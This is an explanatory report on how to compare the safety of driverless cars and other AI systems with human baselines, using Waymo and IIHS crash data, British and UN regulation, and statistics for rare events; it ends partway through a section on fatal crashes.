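# Comparing the safety of AI systems with human baselines when errors are correlated and hard to attribute

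## What does it mean to say that a machine is safer than a person?

Computer systems now drive taxis with nobody at the wheel, mark suspicious areas on medical scans and do office work as software agents (programs, usually built on a language model, that take actions on a computer as well as answer questions). People have always made mistakes in this work, so developers and regulators often judge such a system by whether it causes less harm than the people it replaces. The human baseline is the rate at which people cause harm when doing the same task in the same conditions.

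Most of the evidence comes from driving, because crashes and mileage are routinely recorded. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes its mileage and crashes, and American states keep databases of crashes recorded by police. Comparing the two takes only simple arithmetic, but it depends on harder choices, above all which person to compare the machine with.

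### Rates and ratios

A rate of harm is a number of harmful events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity over which somebody counted them: miles driven, say, or scans read. Take an invented city where people drive 100 million miles in a year and their vehicles figure in injury crashes 400 times. The human rate is 4 per million miles. A driverless fleet in the same city covers 10 million miles and its vehicles figure in injury crashes 20 times, a rate of 2 per million. Dividing the machine's rate by the human rate gives the rate ratio, and the percentage reduction follows from it:

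rate ratio = (20 ÷ 10) ÷ (400 ÷ 100) = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

percentage reduction = 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 50%

A rate ratio and a percentage reduction give the same information. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, reports a rate ratio of 0.32 for Waymo's vehicles, which is equivalent to the 68% reduction it also reports.

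Raw crash counts cannot show whether a machine is safer than a person, because they also depend on how far each drives. If the invented fleet doubled both its mileage and its crashes, its crash rate would not change. Miles per crash, the inverse of the crash rate, misleads in another way. Waymo uses an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of recommended practices for studies of this kind. One automated system drives 1 million miles per crash against a human figure of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, so they look equally good, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers and the second has 50% fewer.

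A crash rate also depends on what is counted. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company's fleet mostly collides with vehicles outside the fleet, so its rate is normally the number of its own vehicles that crashed divided by its own miles. Comparing that rate with a human rate that counts crashes makes the fleet look far worse than it is. In the national figures that Waymo cites for 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved about 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Counting injured people causes a subtler problem. As a fleet grows, more of its crashes will involve two of its own vehicles, so the number of injured people per fleet mile will fall even if each vehicle crashes as often as before.

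Errors in reading medical scans have to be measured with two rates: how often the reader misses a cancer on scans that show one, and how often the reader raises a false alarm on scans that don't. A machine may do better than a human reader on one rate and worse on the other, so we can't tell which is safer from a single percentage.

### Involvement, fault and cause

Driving safety is usually measured by crash involvement, which counts each vehicle in a crash, whoever caused it. If a lorry runs into a car waiting at a red light, both vehicles have a crash involvement. Researchers favour this measure because it is easy to establish whether a vehicle was in a crash. Fault is a legal determination, as Waymo notes when explaining why it publishes no fault figures. Cause is broader than fault, because a driver can contribute to a crash without breaking any rule, and one crash can have several causes.

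Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each reported crash and recorded separately whether the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle and whether it was the primary contributor to the crash. Among front-to-rear crashes serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in about 6% and was likely the primary contributor in 13%. A vehicle hit from behind can still be the primary contributor, for instance if it stopped without good reason.

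Counting crashes by involvement can also leave out a vehicle that contributed to one. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if someone alleges that the vehicle contributed, reasoning that police databases do not list untouched vehicles either. This treats both sides of the comparison alike, but it means that if a car swerves suddenly and causes two others to collide, the swerving car is not counted, whether a person or a computer was driving it.

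Some injuries cannot be attributed to a human driver or a machine alone. In one crash that Teoh and colleagues describe, a human-driven vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise, and the robotaxi then dragged her and probably worsened her injuries. A table of crash involvements has one entry for each vehicle but doesn't show how much of the injury each one caused.

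### Copies, and failures that come together

Human drivers differ from one another, but a thousand robotaxis from one company all run the same software. If that software misreads a certain kind of road sign, every one of those robotaxis is liable to misread it.

Two failures are independent when one does not change the chance of the other. If each of two drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that day is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than that. In the extreme case, where any fault that makes one driver fail also makes the other fail, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1,000.

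If a city has a thousand drivers whose failures are independent, it can expect about one failure a day. Some days will have none, some will have two or three, and practically none will have twenty. If the drivers are instead a thousand perfectly correlated copies, the city will see no failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and a thousand failures on the remaining day. Both cities have the same average, so the rate ratio is 1, but an ambulance service would not regard them as equally safe, because in the second city it would have to respond to a thousand failures in one day.

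Real traffic falls between the two extremes. Human failures are somewhat correlated, because black ice and New Year's Eve raise many people's risk at once. Copies of one system do not all fail together, because they meet different streets at different moments. The difference in how correlated their failures are is a matter of degree, but it can be large.

### Which human?

Whether a machine is "safer than a person" can depend on which person it is compared with. In the invented city, suppose that people drove 10 million of the 100 million miles while drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, and that those miles account for 175 of the 400 crash involvements. Suppose also that we can identify a group of especially careful drivers. The machine's rate is 2 crash involvements per million miles in every comparison.

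| Human baseline (invented figures) | Miles, millions | Crash involvements | Rate per million miles | Machine's rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 100 | 400 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Sober and attentive driving only | 90 | 225 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| The most careful drivers | 30 | 45 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

So the same machine, with the same 20 crash involvements, can have a crash rate that is half the human rate, a fifth below it or a third above it, depending on the comparison. All three results are correct because they are answers to different questions.

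The first row describes the average mile driven, including miles driven by impaired and reckless drivers. It is the right baseline for estimating how a city's road safety would change if machines replaced a cross-section of its present traffic. Waymo defends its use as a comparison with the status quo, and points out that researchers evaluated electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking in the same way. But a robotaxi does not necessarily replace a cross-section of traffic. The comparison overstates its safety benefit if its passengers would otherwise have travelled with a sober professional driver, and understates it if they would have driven home drunk.

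Teoh and colleagues accept average human driving as a legitimate baseline, but say in effect that it compares the machine with how people drive, not how well a person could drive. They add that a lower crash rate than that of humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

The second row concerns how well a person could drive. Waymo represents that person with a reference model called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard as it develops. This is a demanding standard, since even sober drivers spend some of their time looking elsewhere. Waymo uses the model in simulation to assess how well its system avoids collisions, but it publishes no crash rate for NIEON drivers and says that it cannot readily compute one. Police reports may show which crashes involved alcohol, but a crash rate also requires mileage, and no one records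 how many miles people drive sober with their eyes on the road. The same person moves in and out of that state within a single trip. A real study would therefore lack the table's figure of 90 million miles.

Even with that figure, the second row would not isolate the attentive driver's own conduct, because inattentive drivers sometimes hit attentive ones. Skill alone therefore cannot reduce a driver's crash involvement to zero.

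Other baselines fall between these. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers do the work that robotaxis take over, but Waymo knows of no public data on their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. Drivers of recent car models are another useful baseline, because new cars have better safety equipment, and an automated system in a new car might otherwise get credit for the effect of better brakes. The driving conditions have to match too. Crash rates vary so much from place to place that Waymo advises against comparing its fleet with a national average.

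In medicine, the natural baseline is a specialist. For a system that reads scans, that could mean the average radiologist, an expert in the organ being scanned, or a pair of readers who check each other's work. In a clinic with no radiologist, the realistic alternative may be a general practitioner's guess or a scan that nobody reads for a month. A machine that performs worse than the expert could still prevent harm in that clinic, but it would cause harm in a hospital where it replaced the expert.

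### What the law asks for

British law sets a human baseline but defines it qualitatively. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better with the vehicles than without them. The second aim covers all traffic and comes close to what ethicists call a positive risk balance, the requirement that a system cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces.

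The law already holds human drivers to a "careful and competent" benchmark, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The draft statement, which the department put out for consultation on 17 June 2026, sets the standard at equivalence with such drivers. The department's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), argues that this is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes people who are impaired or distracted and people who have the skill but do not always take care.

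It has been hard to agree on how safe automated vehicles should be. The Law Commissions, which review the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, had earlier proposed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. When the previous government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents favoured it and 39% opposed it.

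The Department for Transport's draft sets no numerical target, although some respondents had suggested one, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that British trials are too small to show in the short to medium term whether a vehicle meets such a target, that risk differs between types of road, that police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and that collision statistics arrive only after the decision to authorise. The draft instead describes behaviour, covering control of the vehicle, anticipation of hazards, obedience to traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adaptation to conditions. An examiner can test these before a vehicle carries anyone, but cannot observe the rate of rare failures. The department claims that vehicles which behave this way will collectively improve road safety, but this is a judgement that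 it does not derive from data.

Under one of the draft's ten principles, a developer that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use data that sufficiently represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". For a crash rate, this is very nearly the baseline that Waymo finds it cannot compute in the United States, because the denominator is missing.

The United Nations has chosen almost the same benchmark. On 24 June 2026 the vehicle standards forum of its Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved two parallel texts on automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that both require an automated system to be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must show this through a safety case, a documented argument that draws on simulation,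 track tests and driving on real roads.

Neither text is worldwide law yet. UN Regulation No. 185 is meant to bind the countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Japan and the members of the European Union. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations gave the contracting parties six months to object, so the regulation cannot count as adopted before the end of January 2027, and it will fail if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month until the new rules took effect, which is too short for this regulation. The companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and has no force in any of them until their own regulators write it into domestic rules.

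The term "competent and careful driver" is still undefined. In May 2026 the British government proposed wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, either by modelling a reference driver or by listing behaviours. Another proposed amendment to the document says that no single approach is presumed better. If that wording is adopted, two manufacturers could meet the same requirement using different definitions of a competent and careful driver.

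The American rules most relevant to the comparison require companies to report crashes but don't set a required level of driving skill. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving vehicles to report crashes, including any that cause property damage, however small. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required crash reports nationwide since 2021, and in June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, and Teoh and colleagues found that only Waymo had published enough of it for a comparison.

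### Where nobody has measured the human

Human baselines are well documented for driving. Researchers also often report a human score beside a language model's score, but the quality of those baselines is poor. In a position paper, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of them against a checklist of good practice, which covers how people are chosen and recruited, how the test is run and how the results are reported. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about who performs better. For example, if researchers report that a model beat people on a set of legal questions but don't describe those people, a reader cannot tell whether it beat lawyers or hurried crowd workers.

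Most of these baselines measure how often people answer correctly, not how much harm their errors cause. Most tasks that software agents perform have no measured human baseline for harm. There is no equivalent of police records for errors such as overwriting a spreadsheet or sending a payment to the wrong account.

The unit of exposure is also unsettled for AI agents, whereas for driving there is broad agreement on miles. A clerk who makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 actions and takes 500 actions a day causes an average of one harm every two days. An agent that makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 actions and takes 20,000 actions a day causes an average of two harms a day. The agent's rate of harm is a tenth of the clerk's per action but four times the clerk's per day.

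### Three difficulties

Even after someone has chosen a baseline, matched the conditions and counted everything correctly, three difficulties remain. First, machines and people make different errors. A computer does not get drunk, but it may fail where any sober person would have managed, so a lower total can still include new harms to people whom human drivers would have spared. Second, copies of a system share its errors, so a good record over many miles may provide less independent evidence than the mileage suggests, and one fault can cause failures in many places at once. Third, people disagree about what caused a harm, so the number attributed to the machine, rather than to other causes nearby, depends on who is counting.

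## How much safer are driverless cars, and how far does the answer depend on the human baseline?

Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars have been in about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) both report this figure, even though Waymo's human baseline is two and a half times IIHS's overall and five times as high in San Francisco. The evidence that these cars crash less is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how many crashes they prevent.

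### Two sets of results

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub. The edition with data to June 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human baseline of 3.77. They had roughly 182 injury crashes in total, where human drivers at the baseline rate would have had 1,023. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% rarer. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer, with about three against an expected 58.

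The serious-injury figure is the least certain of these. Waymo classifies such crashes from police reports, and marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication. Three late reports of serious injury would double Waymo's rate, though it would still be 90% below the human rate.

The percentages hardly change between editions. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), posted on 24 June with data to March, reports reductions of 94% for serious injuries and 82% each for injuries and airbag deployments. But each edition includes all the miles from the previous one, so recent driving would have to change a lot to shift the percentages noticeably.

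Teoh and colleagues, at the Institute, examined a smaller and earlier part of the same driving. They compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 per million for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40 (a range that allows for chance variation in the counts). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate.

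| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 0.25 and 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 0.31 and 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 0.39 and 1.73 |
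| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 0 and 1.42 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 0.28 and 1.49 |

The Austin result is very weak evidence because it comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate instead of 3% above it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its hub lists an injury-crash rate there of 0.52, against a baseline of 3.25.

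San Francisco's 35% is based on more driving, but the human rate may be too low. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, point out that California requires police forces to send only injury crashes to the state database, and that some forces send few or none of their damage-only crashes. The Institute's figures are consistent with this: 53% of human crash involvements in San Francisco included an injury, against 29% in Phoenix, although Arizona's lower reporting threshold for damage ($300, against $1,000 in California) would also reduce Phoenix's share. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its hub, citing the missing Californian records in its release notes. For injury crashes, which the police have to report, Waymo's rate was below the human rate by similar amounts in San Francisco (76%), Phoenix (81%) and Los Angeles (77%).

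The two studies have separate publishers but are not fully independent. The Institute's 50 million miles are included in Waymo's 271 million. Both studies use mileage data supplied by Waymo and crash reports that the company files with the federal government. Researchers from Waymo and the Institute also co-wrote the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which is on its way to becoming an international standard. Under the checklist, researchers should reconcile the different reporting rules for automated vehicles and human drivers, and match driving conditions as closely as the data allow. However, the Institute decided for itself which crashes to count, and it built its human baseline differently from Waymo's.

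Earlier work also found fewer crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts two papers. In the first, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human baseline over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. The second extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, and the hub's figures have since superseded both.

### Which crashes count

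Driverless-car companies have had to report far more of their crashes than human drivers do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that until the federal reporting threshold rose in June 2025, even scraping a car's underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. A human driver usually has to call the police only after an injury or about $1,000 of damage, and often doesn't call them even then.

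Teoh and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by narrowing the list of driverless-car incidents. They started with 1,692 federal records from all companies, merged duplicates to get 977 incidents, and removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736. The three researchers then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. Incidents with an airbag deployment always qualified, but those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene usually did not. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups.

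This step matters more than any other in the study, because the threshold for counting an incident determines whether Waymo's cars look more or less dangerous than human drivers. Before it, Waymo had 372 incidents in driverless operation, or 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate of police-reported crashes. After it, 64 incidents remained, which put Waymo's rate 68% below the human one. If the researchers had counted only the 25 incidents they were confident about, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below.

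The judgement would have to be very wrong, though, to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo's vehicles would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes. Their actual count would reach that number only if 139 of the 308 incidents the researchers excluded, or 45%, should have been included.

The researchers also checked their judgement against signs of police involvement in the federal records. These appeared in 68% of the incidents they had called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. That ordering gives some support to their classification, but the check doesn't support their view that their count is, if anything, too high for the automated cars. The excluded group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 incidents, slightly more than the 87 or so with signs of police involvement in the two groups they counted. Police may attend a minor scrape because a robotaxi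 is in it, so not all of the 92 belong in the count. If the same 16% held for Waymo's driverless cars and every such incident were added to the count, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% below the human one.

Waymo avoids most of this problem by comparing only injuries and airbag deployments, which companies must report under every version of the rules. Some doubtful cases remain. After outsiders examined its data in 2024, the company began to count crashes with an alleged injury of unknown severity, which added four cases from earlier editions. It also decided to count a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into a Waymo car's lane. The contact with the car hurt nobody, but a police database would have listed the whole sequence as an injury crash.

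### Injuries that never reach the police

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so crash databases can miss them. Waymo adds these missing crashes to the human count, whereas the Institute removed minor incidents from the driverless cars' count. If only 68 of every 100 injury crashes are recorded, the recorded human rate must be divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

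The correction is reasonable in principle, because Waymo must report every alleged injury, including those that an ordinary driver would settle at the roadside. Its size is less certain, because the 32% is a national estimate from crash records, insurance data and a telephone survey, and Waymo concedes that the true figure may vary by city. The error bars on the hub do not include this uncertainty. Teoh and colleagues observe that the method also assumes that unreported crashes resemble the minor ones that companies do report.

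Without the correction, Waymo's overall baseline would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. This is a harsh test because it counts every injury alleged against Waymo but only the human injury crashes that police recorded. The airbag comparison is another check, because Waymo applies no correction to it and still finds 82% fewer crashes.

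### Matching the roads, the cars and the streets

Both studies leave out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did little or no driving in these periods. Freeways have few junctions and no pedestrians, so including them in the human baseline alone would have compared different kinds of driving. Waymo also restricts its baseline to passenger vehicles, while the Institute includes all vehicle types because the mileage for its urban areas is not broken down by type. This difference matters little, since passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles.

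Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re to separate the effect of newer cars from that of the software. The study, still under peer review according to the hub, covers 25 million miles and uses insurance claims instead of police records. Claims for injuries to other people were 92% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% less frequent than for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. On that evidence, newer cars account for very little of Waymo's advantage.

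Streets within one city differ much more. Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which often means dense districts where people crash more. Waymo therefore reweights the human baseline towards the places its fleet uses. In the method of Chen and colleagues, who all work for the company, a county becomes a grid of cells of about half a square mile each. The researchers work out the human crash rate in each cell and then average the cells in proportion to the fleet's miles:

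reweighted human rate = sum of (fleet miles in cell × human rate in cell) ÷ total fleet miles

Suppose people in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. A driverless fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a human baseline of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. If the fleet's rate is 4, it is a third higher than the citywide human rate but a fifth lower than the rate for people with the same mix of downtown and suburban driving.

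In practice, reweighting usually raises the human baseline. With data to July 2024, it raised Waymo's injury baseline across all its cities by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and the airbag baseline by 18%. Chen and colleagues found increases of 10% to 47% in San Francisco and 12% to 20% around Phoenix, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase.

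These adjustments favour Waymo, but that is not a reason to dismiss them. Without them, an operator that kept to quiet suburbs would look safer than it was. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a similar case in San Francisco. In early testing, the fleet drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, the human crash rate for the areas it drove in was more than 30% above that average.

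If the 29% still holds, removing the reweighting from the current hub would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 77%. Removing the underreporting correction as well would lower it to about 66%.

The Institute does not reweight within urbanised areas, and it pools the four cities by human mileage. Weighting them by Waymo's mileage instead lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 police-reported crashes per million miles, and the reduction from 68% to 67%. Differences within cities are harder to correct for. Even with freeways excluded, at least a fifth of the human crash involvements in the Institute's data were on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. Waymo had no crash involvements on such roads, and nearly half of its involvements were on roads with limits of 25 or less. Waymo may therefore have driven in denser areas than the Institute's average human driver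 but on slower roads, and these data don't show how far the two effects offset each other.

Waymo's human baseline also does not account for time of day, because its mileage figures are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for time of day in San Francisco, using traffic estimates from 2016, the human baseline changed by between −2% and +16%. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since used a new source of mileage data to build baselines by hour and day in *Do time of day and day of week matter*.

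### Cars with nobody in them

Part of the reduction in injury crashes comes from robotaxis sometimes driving empty, rather than from how well the software drives. A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, and the Waymo car was empty in 31 of them. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied.

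Empty seats probably explain only a modest part of the benefit. Waymo counts an injury to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and its airbags go off whether or not a seat is occupied. Airbag crashes and injury crashes fell by the same proportion, whereas airbag crashes should have fallen clearly less if empty seats explained most of the benefit. The Institute's comparison of all police-reportable crashes, with or without injury, also shows a large reduction.

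Empty cars bias a comparison of driving ability, but they help lower a city's injury total because fewer people are at risk, provided that robotaxis do not add much traffic. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but the effect also depends on which trips robotaxis replace. At the hub's rates, 5.6 robotaxi miles produce as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile, so a robotaxi that replaces a car trip could drive several empty miles for each passenger-carrying mile without adding injury crashes. With one empty mile for each passenger-carrying mile, it would still have 64% fewer injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile than the human baseline. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk may remove no car from the road, in which case its crashes add to the total. Waymo does not publish how many of its miles are empty.

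### San Francisco, measured twice

The human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's hub and 1.27 in the Institute's study. Both figures cover people driving on ordinary streets and count the vehicles involved in crashes where somebody was hurt. Most of the gap between them has an identifiable source.

| Human injury-crash rate, San Francisco | Per million miles |
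|---|---|
| Waymo's baseline as published | 6.71 |
| After removing the underreporting correction (× 0.68) | about 4.6 |
| After also removing the reweighting (÷ 1.10 to 1.47) | about 3.1 to 4.1 |
| The Institute's rate for 2022 and for 2023 | 1.39 |
| The Institute's rate for 2022–2024 together | 1.27 |

The underreporting correction accounts for a factor of about 1.5. For reweighting, the table uses the full range that Chen and colleagues found across severity levels in San Francisco, from 10% to 47%.

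The choice of years makes only a small difference. The Institute's human rate fell from 1.39 in 2023 to 1.09 in 2024 because recorded mileage jumped from 8.2 to 10.5 billion while the number of crashes barely changed. Teoh and colleagues think the jump may reflect a data error or a change in how the state reports.

The remaining difference, a factor of between two and three, is most likely due to the areas studied. Chen and colleagues used San Francisco County, which is a dense city, while the Institute used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. Differences in vehicle types and in how each team located crashes with missing coordinates may also contribute. The published figures are not detailed enough to calculate exactly how much each difference matters.

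Waymo's own rate in San Francisco also differs between the two studies, at 0.67 on the hub and 0.31 in the Institute's study. The studies cover different periods, and the Institute counted an injury only if it judged the crash police-reportable, which excluded many minor ones. Each study is roughly consistent within itself, because Waymo counts injuries generously for both its cars and human drivers, while the Institute counts them strictly for both. The harshest test compares Waymo's higher figure for its own cars with the Institute's lower figure for people, even though the two count injuries differently.

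| San Francisco, injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human | Reduction | Avoided per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's hub | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 6.0 |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% | 1.0 |
| Waymo's rate from the hub, human rate from Teoh and colleagues | 0.67 | 1.27 | 47% | 0.6 |

Waymo's cars do better in every row, even the one deliberately unfair to them, but the size of the benefit depends on the baseline. Over the 82.4 million miles Waymo has driven in the Bay Area, its own baseline implies about 500 avoided injury crashes, while the difference in the Institute's rates would imply about 80. The percentages, 90% and 76%, make the two studies' results look much closer than they are.

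In its post of 24 September 2026, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and claims that at least 841 people avoided injury. That figure depends on the human baseline, because it is the number of crashes the baseline predicts minus the number that happened, assuming one injured person per crash. About 500 of the 841 come from the Bay Area, which has 30% of the miles. Removing only the underreporting correction would bring the total closer to 510. It is fair to call the data unequivocal about the direction of the effect, but Waymo presents an estimate as a minimum when it says "at least 841".

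The baseline also changes between editions of Waymo's hub. For San Francisco, it was 7.91 in an older copy and is 6.71 in the current one. Some change is expected because the weights follow a growing fleet, and new crash data could also change it. The reduction barely changed, from 89% to 90%, because Waymo's own rate fell too.

### Roads and companies outside the figures

Neither study covers freeways, where 22% of the human crash involvements in the Institute's cities took place. Freeway crashes can be far more violent than those on city streets, so the results for surface streets do not establish how safe these cars are at high speed. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human crash rates for a future freeway comparison, but the hub still lists Waymo's freeway mileage as too limited for one. Snow is also missing, because none of the five areas gets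 much of it. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October 2026, but the hub's data stop in June and include none of the three cities.

The larger omission is comparable data on other companies. Waymo is still the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. The Institute identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, a smaller competitor, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company that was comparable with Waymo's.

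When mileage data are missing, researchers sometimes use one type of crash as a proxy for miles driven. They often choose crashes in which a car is hit from behind, assuming that these happen to all cars equally often per mile. Scanlon and colleagues, in their paper on scientific consensus, doubt that this works for automated vehicles, and the Institute's figures suggest why. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although with only 13 such crashes the true difference could be close to zero. Using those crashes as a proxy for mileage would put Waymo's overall crash rate 47% below the human rate, not 68%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files federal reports. It compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human-driven cars.

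Waymo's safety record cannot be used to judge companies whose records are missing. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco while Waymo and Cruise were both running driverless cars there. Waymo's rate was below the human baseline, and Cruise's was well above it. Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023.

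## How much driving does it take to know?

Injury crashes are common enough that a few million miles of driving can show whether a driverless fleet has fewer of them than human drivers do. Fatal crashes are so much rarer that 271 million driverless miles were not enough to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of those. Even that total may overstate the evidence, because the software and the roads changed during those miles.

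### Counting rare events

Suppose that crashes of some kind happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. Multiplying the rate by the miles driven gives the expected number of crashes, m. The actual number varies by chance, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count:

probability of exactly k crashes = m^k × e^(−m) ÷ k!

For zero crashes, this formula reduces to e^(−m), where m is the expected number of crashes. The chance of seeing none is 37% when one is expected and 5% when three are expected. This is the basis of the rule of three. If a fleet has driven n miles without a certain kind of crash, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ n per mile, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no such crashes would be less than 5%.

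Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles (one every 45 million miles). They found none for Waymo in about 50 million miles, and assumed none had gone unreported because a death would have drawn heavy press coverage. But at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce only 1.1 fatal involvements on average, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about one time in three (e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33). By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. To rule out a rate equal to that of human drivers at the 95% level, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal involvement.

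The enormous human mileage adds little precision to the comparison. In an example from Waymo, based on an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles (71% below the human rate), more human driving hardly narrows the margin of error once the human baseline exceeds 100 million miles. The number of events in the smaller record matters much more. Chance variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so Waymo's 182 or so injury crashes are uncertain by about 13, or 7%, whereas a count of four would be uncertain by two, or 50%.

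### The fatal crashes so far

Since the Institute's study period ended, three people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025, a collision in San Francisco between an empty Waymo car and at least five other vehicles killed one person. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car; the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver. Also in 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo car, and the impact threw the rider into the road.

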